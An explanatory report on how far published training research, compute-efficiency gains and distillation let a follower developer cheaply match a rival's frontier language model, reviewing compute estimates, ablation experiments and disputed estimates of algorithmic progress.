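# Can published research let a developer cheaply reproduce a rival's frontier AI model?

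## What would it mean to reproduce a rival's frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and work through a physics problem, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them.

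When one developer (the leader) reaches a new capability first, other developers (followers) try to match it, preferably for less money. A follower can read the published research on training, and it can ask the leader's model questions and study the answers. How much this helps affects how long a leader stays ahead and how many people can eventually build a given capability. It also matters for export controls, the rules a government uses to stop its companies from selling advanced AI chips to certain countries, because those rules restrict hardware but not methods published in papers.

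### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes its prediction using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions.

Developers train a model in two stages, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and each error leads to a small correction of the parameters. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it has only learned to continue text, so it may answer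 a question with a list of further questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labour, so a shortage of chips should hinder a follower most in pre-training.

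### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. To learn from the token, the software then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, so the total is 6N per token.

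The formula is an approximation because it ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues found this part to be small for the models they studied. Researchers have also counted N in different ways. Kaplan's group left out the tables that convert tokens into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this discrepancy. The difference hardly matters for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

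Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and by six gives an estimated training compute of 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, though the company may well have used the same formula.

The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers are divided into sub-networks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters per token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The model uses only the active parameters to process each token, so the convention, which *UberWeb* (2026) also follows, is to use their number as N. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3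 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.5 times as much. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison got a factor of eleven by comparing the hours of chip time that the two companies used. Using all 671 billion parameters as N would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly imply that DeepSeek had used more compute than Meta.

The formula here measures only the pre-training of one model. The developer also uses compute for post-training, earlier experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and generating synthetic training data. Together these make up its research compute, which can be much larger than the compute for the final training run. DeepSeek's much-quoted cost figure, for instance, leaves out earlier research and experiments.

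### What counts as a match

"Reproduce" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people slide between them.

In the loosest sense, reproducing a rival's model means matching its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a standard way of marking the answers. Scores are public and easy to check, so most claims to have caught up rely on them. But whether one model matches another can depend on the benchmark. In Meta's own comparison from July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 59.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Nexus, a test of how well models use software tools, Llama scored 58.7 and Claude 45.7.

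A follower might instead aim for broad usefulness, so that a customer could swap the leader's model for the follower's and get the same work done. This is harder to achieve and much harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which good test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out much of the messiness of real tasks. Developers can widen the gap by tuning a model to the tests. A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats this as a reason for only mild scepticism about benchmark gains, since models that improve on tests do generalise to some extent.

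In the strictest sense, reproducing a model means rebuilding it with the same architecture, data and training steps, so that the result behaves like the original down to its mistakes. A commercial follower seldom needs this. Rebuilding a model is also different from having a copy of it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but a person with an exact copy may still not know how to make the next model.

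### What a follower needs

Meta's researchers name three levers in developing a good model: data, scale, and managing complexity. A slightly different list is useful for a developer trying to reproduce a rival's model: methods, compute, data, and engineering know-how. The developer obtains each of these in a different way.

Methods are ideas that someone can write down, such as an architecture, a training objective, or a rule for choosing the model's size. They pass easily from one developer to another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on DeepSeek's newer models, reports that the company replaced the mathematical function that scores how well each expert suits a token, and names both the old function and the new one. A competent engineer could probably copy that change in an afternoon.

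Compute does not travel this way at all. A follower has to buy chips or rent them, and then power them for months.

Published research only partly covers training data. Meta describes its cleaning of web text in some detail. It removed duplicate pages, then near-duplicate documents, then any line that appeared more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents. It trained small classifiers to pick out high-quality pages, and settled on a final mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in many languages. Another developer can repeat each of these steps and still end up with a different corpus, because Meta did not release its own. DeepSeek disclosed less about its 14.8 trillion tokens, which Willison noted are "not otherwise documented". A developer can also use the rival model's answers as training data, a practice called distillation.

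Engineering know-how is what a team learns by running very large training jobs, such as how to keep thousands of chips busy and how to tell early that a run is going wrong. Its importance shows in the methods developers avoid. Meta chose a conventional architecture for Llama 3 over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability", and kept its post-training simple because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. DeepSeek did use a mixture of experts, and had to stop the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts while the others sat idle. The V3 report presents a new balancing strategy for this problem. Publishing the solution turns know-how into a method that the next developer can start from. But that developer still has some of the work to do, because getting a published design to run takes much longer than reading about it. For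 V4, DeepSeek lifted a limit on how widely the router could spread tokens across machines, and had to redesign the way it divides the computation among chips to keep training efficient.

### Who publishes, and who has stopped

A developer can publish a paper or technical report explaining its methods, the code that implements them, the model's weights, or the training data. Published code saves others from implementing the methods themselves, and anyone with the weights has the finished model. Meta and DeepSeek have published long technical reports and weights for the models above, but not the training data.

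The leading American developers now disclose far less about their best models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, covers safety testing at length but has only a few short paragraphs on data and training, with no parameter count, architecture or compute figure. European Union law requires OpenAI to publish a little more. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticks a box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, names the public web archive Common Crawl as one source, and lists three of its own earlier models among the generators of its synthetic data. That is too little to calculate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, because the parameter count (N) is missing and the token count (D) has only a lower bound. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026) that it trained the model on a "proprietary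 mix" of public, private and synthetic data. DeepLearning.AI (2026), in *Behold Mythos!*, listed that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its academic partners have tried to measure this secrecy by scoring large developers on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. The index's website (2025) notes that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing weights did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, while IBM got 95.

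So the published research a follower can read comes largely from other followers, universities and the leaders' older papers. Some of those older papers matter a great deal. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture nearly all of these models share.

### Putting a number on a method

Researchers need a common unit to compare the benefit of a new architecture with that of a cleaner dataset, and they usually choose compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a ratio for this purpose, called the compute-equivalent gain. The ratio was meant for techniques that developers apply after the initial training, but it works for any technique.

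In an invented example, a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a model that scores 60 on a test. It then uses the same compute and a better data filter to train a second model, which scores 66. Without the filter, the developer would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 66. The filter's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts, or 3. A follower who learns about the filter can reach 66 with a third of the compute it would otherwise need.

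This multiple depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues point out that teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a large multiple of training compute would, but do little for anything else, whereas extra training compute tends to help with all kinds of tasks.

The gain from a technique may also depend on the size of the training run. The Epoch AI essay plots capability as a line that rises with training compute. A simple improvement shifts the whole line to the left, so the gain is the same at every scale. Scale-dependent techniques make the line steeper, so their gain grows with the size of the run. One might save a factor of 2 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 10 at 10²⁴ (invented figures again). A developer who tests such a technique in a small experiment will undervalue it. If two developers read the same paper, the one with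 more chips will benefit more.

### Putting a number on a reproduction

For the follower's result as a whole, a natural measure is the recovered share, the part of the gap between a baseline and the rival's model that the reproduction closes:

recovered share = (new score − baseline score) ÷ (rival's score − baseline score)

This fraction is 0% if the new model is no better than the baseline and 100% if it equals the rival. Researchers who study how well weak models can supervise strong ones call the same fraction "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces to Burns and colleagues in 2023. The scores in this table are invented.

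| Test and baseline | Baseline | Reproduction | Rival | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, old model as baseline | 40 | 70 | 80 | 75% |
| Test A, newer model as baseline | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50% |
| Test B, old model as baseline | 30 | 45 | 90 | 25% |

The reproduction is the same model in every row. A weak baseline makes it look better, because the share of the gap it closes then includes progress that everybody in the field had already made. The choice of test can matter even more. If the baseline scores close to the rival, the share becomes useless. With a baseline at 79 and a rival at 80, a chance difference of one point in the reproduction's score moves the result from zero to 100%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid once the baseline outscores the rival.

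A follower with a recovered share of 75% may have done less than three quarters of the work. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on Test A. The reproduction in the top row is ten points short of the rival, so closing the remaining gap by scale alone would take ten times the compute that the follower has already spent.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Both measures describe a single point in time, but followers also care about speed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two rates that are easy to confuse.

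Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. If the first model to score 80 took 10²⁶ FLOP, and another developer reached 80 a year later with 10²⁵, catch-up progress at that level was tenfold in the year. Progress at the frontier concerns capabilities that no model has yet. It is the extra capability that the best models gain from better methods, for a given growth in compute. This is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute. They usually do so by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

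The two rates can differ, and Scher gives reasons why catching up might be faster. Unlike the leader, a follower can train on data generated by a stronger model. The follower also knows that the result is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. On the other hand, extra compute may yield less and less improvement at the frontier, in which case better methods would matter more there than anywhere else.

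Outsiders can calculate catch-up progress from a release date, a benchmark score and an estimate of training compute. Secrecy can make training compute hard to estimate, so Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. One reader of the post raised a more basic problem, which is that training compute is no longer a fair proxy for what a capability costs. A reasoning model uses much of its compute each time it answers a question, so a follower's model can be cheap to train but expensive to use.

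## How much do published techniques save when they are tested directly?

The most direct way to measure how much a training technique saves is to train two models that differ only in that technique and compare the compute each needs to reach the same result. The experimenters know exactly how much compute they used, so they don't need figures that developers keep secret. Experiments are also useful where data on released models is too sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study of such models, had too little data to test whether better methods save more in larger training runs, and assumed that they save the same at every size. But experiments are expensive because each comparison takes several training runs, so academic groups use models thousands of times smaller than the ones a follower would want to match.

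### Removing one technique at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. For each version they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections during training, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and at 5.3 a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

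| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Turns errors into corrections of the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17× |
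| Different learning-rate schedules | Shrink the corrections as training goes on | under 1.05× |

None of the changes reached a 2× gain, and some of the measured gain may come from how well the settings were tuned more than from the methods themselves. Gundlach and colleagues mention later work that nearly closed the gap between SGD and AdamW just by tuning SGD better.

### Gains that do not multiply

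A follower would adopt all these techniques together, and the combined gain may be smaller than the product of the individual gains. For four of the changes (normalisation, position encoding, SwiGLU and the schedule), that product is 3.55×. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four in one model, they measured a difference of only 1.33×, although another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7×.

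They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a saving of 21.7×, but the experiment gave 7.9×. They suggest that taking one part out of a finished design can make that part look more valuable than it was, just as a Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits.

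A larger test, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), shows the same pattern, though the paper does not stress it. Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, pairing openly published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 recipe saved 3.7× in compute over the 2019 one, and the 2025 text saved 12× over the 2019 text, which would multiply to 44×. But the joint improvement, reported as 1.57× a year, compounds to only about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score roughly add up, but the savings in compute clearly do not multiply.

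Commercial developers know about this problem. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company periodically combined many proposed changes in one training run at the next-larger model size, partly to find interactions between them early.

### When the saving grows with the size of the run

The compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent technique varies with the amount of compute used, so Gundlach and colleagues express it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss, the new method needs C ÷ f(C). For a technique that halves the compute needed at every scale, f(C) is always 2.

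To find out whether the transformer is scale-dependent, they trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that remains however good the model gets, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and the exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so extra compute reduces the LSTM's loss more slowly.

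The small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow substantially with compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72. The saving f(C) is C divided by this amount, so it grows in proportion to C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This fits the measured savings, which were 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a stricter loss of 4.4, which takes an LSTM roughly a hundred times as much compute to reach.

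By contrast, the older transformer, with the four components reverted, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Those four refinements mostly shift the curve without making it steeper.

The other scale-dependent change is a revised rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan's group advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from the two studies' formulas, assuming Chinchilla's is true, and did not train models to test it. The calculated saving is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

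At that budget, they extrapolate a gain of 352× from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6× from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models that they took from other papers. The total is about 3,360×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from historical models. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to compare their shares of the total is on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88%.

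The measured rate of progress therefore also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute but never improves its method. Its efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain would stay at 2×, showing no progress. Both calculations are correct, but the useful baseline for a follower is the method it would otherwise use, and hardly anyone would now choose an LSTM.

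### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally in training runs of any size, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large ones. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50× for the transformer and 7 to 11× for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7× each for two compute-independent techniques, rotary encodings and layer normalisation. These estimates are rough. For example, the 11× for mixture of experts is the ratio of chip hours between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in many other ways, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge.

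Several techniques were then tested on two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A gain below 1 means the technique wasted compute.

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
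| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

FlashAttention rearranges a calculation to suit the memory of a graphics chip. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its gain measured in FLOP is close to 1, because FLOP counts don't capture savings that leave the number of operations almost unchanged.

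Sanderson and colleagues read the table as support for their classification, and the results in the first two rows do change in the expected direction. But neither technique was useful even in the larger model. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The 3.5× figure in the paper's abstract applies only to the smaller model. The sparse attention results are also odd, because in the larger model the technique reached a lower loss than the baseline with the same number of training steps, which should have given a gain above 1 by the paper's own definition. The experiment is weak evidence about scale because it covers only two model sizes and the results are so uneven.

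### Do results from tiny models hold at the frontier?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the paper drew conclusions about training at 10²³ FLOP from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The scaling exponents might change between those two scales, and better training data could explain part of the same historical progress.

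The paper's sensitivity analysis supports the first worry. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could range from 485× to 35,860×, rather than 3,360×, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that a few changes matter most is fairly robust, but the size of the total is not. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Their models read passages of only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for techniques for handling long texts to help.

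Reflection AI's experience suggests that tests on models this small are unreliable for predicting how well a technique will work in larger ones. The company tests each change on a series of models with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before using it at 23 billion. It found "little signal" below 500 million, and every model that Gundlach's and Sanderson's groups trained was smaller than that. Reflection AI also disregards any change in efficiency smaller than 5%, because chance differences between runs can be that large. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

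More recently, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared several transformer designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tuned each design separately so that a badly tuned baseline would not exaggerate the benefit of the new ones. Their best design, which adds layers partway through training, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 relative to a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, and by a factor of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the second figure, they trained a model with eight times the compute of any run used to fit their scaling curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction.

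This is much better evidence that a gain can grow with scale, from runs about ten thousand times larger than Gundlach's LSTMs. But the gain is modest, and Chen and colleagues project only 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. With about one-twentieth of the compute, their largest model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, on a set of benchmarks. If the new design accounts for 1.8× of that saving, other changes since 2020, including the training text, account for the remaining factor of about 11.

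Researchers still disagree about which techniques get better with scale. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps an advantage of about 40% over AdamW at every size, as long as its settings are scaled correctly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage shrinks in larger runs. It also proposes an optimiser, ADANA, whose advantage shrinks or grows with scale depending on one setting. A follower that copied ADANA but chose the wrong value for that setting might see the benefit in a small test and lose much of it in the full run.

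Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much depends on scale. It disputes their constant 2× gain for mixture of experts, citing two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Those estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite Forethought's article and accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but they leave those methods out because their history stops in 2023.

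### Gains from post-training

All these experiments concern pre-training. Forethought knows of no work that cleanly measures f(C) for post-training, so the available figures for it come from comparing finished models.

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023, collecting published results for techniques that improve an existing model, such as teaching it to use tools, writing better prompts, or generating several answers and choosing the best. Most techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The study's summary highlights techniques equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase for less than 1% of the training cost. Some techniques also made each answer up to about 100 times as expensive. These estimates predate reasoning models, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

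Reasoning training was a larger change. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) put the gain at roughly 10×. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the reasoning model o1, and divided this by the compute for GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a version of the graduate-level science test, the result was about 9×. A comparison of two Claude models gave a similar central estimate, with a range from 1× to 100×.

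The estimate depends on guesses about which models share a base model, and it includes gains from longer thinking as well as from training. In the Claude comparison, longer thinking produced about half of the gain and used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Because gains multiply, if the total is 10×, an even split gives about 3× for training and 3× for longer thinking. The benefits also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

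Early reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for the original model, but this stage can now take more compute than pre-training. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type. The reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training, and Reflection AI says the model was still improving as it received more.

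A small follower may also gain less from the same method, because a weak model that rarely succeeds produces few attempts for reinforcement learning to reward. Forethought therefore thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale, though it says the evidence is inconclusive.

### What a small follower gains

The published improvements to the transformer seem to reduce pre-training compute by less than 10×. Patel and Han measured a 3.7× reduction for recipes from 2019 to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay that relies partly on Gundlach's results, gives a guess of less than 10× since 2018, excluding the gains from the transformer itself and from tuning it correctly.

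The essay checks this guess against nanochat, an inexpensive model that matches GPT-2 on a group of benchmarks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests a rough breakdown of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from engineering that uses the chips more efficiently. The last two multiply to about 12×. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss entirely to algorithmic progress, although faster chips also shorten training.

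Nanochat's result is useful to a developer that wants to match a model from 2019. Matching a current model is harder because the leader's model already uses the published techniques that work. A follower that adopts them removes a disadvantage but does not make up for having less compute.

A follower can fall further behind when both developers adopt a scale-dependent technique. Suppose the follower has 10²⁰ FLOP, the leader has 10²⁵, and both adopt the growing transformer that Chen and colleagues tested. The follower's compute becomes equivalent to 1.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP and, if the projection is right, the leader's becomes equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵. The leader's advantage grows from 100,000-fold to about 174,000-fold, even though both developers became more efficient.

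Forethought makes a similar comparison over time, using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for a developer whose compute grew with the field, but only 155× for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155× gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which a follower can do only once.

Publication spares a follower much of the search for good techniques. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that large developers have an advantage in finding scale-dependent techniques, which can look useless in small tests. Multi-query attention was one example in the Sanderson experiments, which Josephson worked on. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of post-training, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers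 can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. A follower that reads about the technique can skip many of those experiments, but it still needs a large training run to get the full saving.

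## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The experiments suggest that published refinements to the transformer have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. Studies of released models give much higher figures, from about 3× to 60× a year. The rate greatly affects how much compute a follower needs. Suppose a leader first reaches some capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls by 3× a year, a follower can match it three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. At 20× a year, the follower would need about 10²² FLOP, roughly 300 times less.

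Released models reflect everything their developers did, including work on data and post-training that the experiments left out. But outsiders can compare only the models that companies happened to release.

### Three times a year

The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating how well a language model predicted text to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, and its release date. They attributed the improvement that size and training text could not explain to better methods, then calculated how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

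"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8× reduction each year, usually rounded to 3×. Over the eleven years studied, the compute needed fell by a factor of 22,000, or about 2.5× a year.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, reviewed this and later estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the 2024 figure runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. At 1.5× a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 86 over eleven years.

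The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has worked out how this could bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the statistical model attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and so underestimates progress in methods. It overestimates that progress if developers with little compute tend to have better methods. In a simple simulation, Whitfill got errors of up to 4× in either direction. Using some experimental results, he found weak evidence that the 2024 estimate was nine times too high. Ho takes this to mean that the growth rate could be nine times slower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, 3× a year becomes about 1.13×.

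A commenter on Steve Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave an example of how much developers can differ in how efficiently they use compute. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A calculation based on the assumption that newer methods are better would rank these models in the wrong order. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much material from books, so its advantage may have come from data.

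### The cheapest model at each score

Ho's data end before reasoning models appeared. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher looked at models from March 2023 to September 2025 and used a simpler method, which also captures gains from post-training. He took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks.

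Scher set thresholds at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he put the models that had reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less training compute than any before them. He then plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against time and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

At a threshold of 30, for example, 31 models qualified and five of them set a record, the first on 24 December 2024 and the last on 10 September 2025. The fitted line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, or a factor of about 17. But the records span only 260 days, during which the line fell by a factor of about 7.4, so the 17× figure assumes that the same pace would have continued for a full year.

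| Minimum score | Models that set a record | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, using weights he chose himself and giving zero weight to thresholds of 50 and above. This mean was 1.76, or 57× a year, which he rounded to the 60× in his title.

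Leaving out the row for the 45 threshold lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×, while the median stays at 16×. Scher's forecast for the following year was more cautious than his title. Taking earlier studies into account, he expected a 20× fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

### The dispute over the slopes

When Scher used only the most trustworthy compute estimates, the rates ranged from 1.15× to 19,400× a year. When he included the least trustworthy ones, the rate for one threshold was more than 10¹⁶× a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he was not confident in any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed.

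He had also tested how much each slope depended on a single model by removing the record-setters one at a time. At a threshold of 30, the result stayed between about 14× and 26× a year. At 10, it ranged from 1.15× to ten million× a year. Estimates based on very short periods can also be unreliable. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

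Shah next objected to two of the starting models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient next to them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah then withdrew his claim that these two models drove the result.

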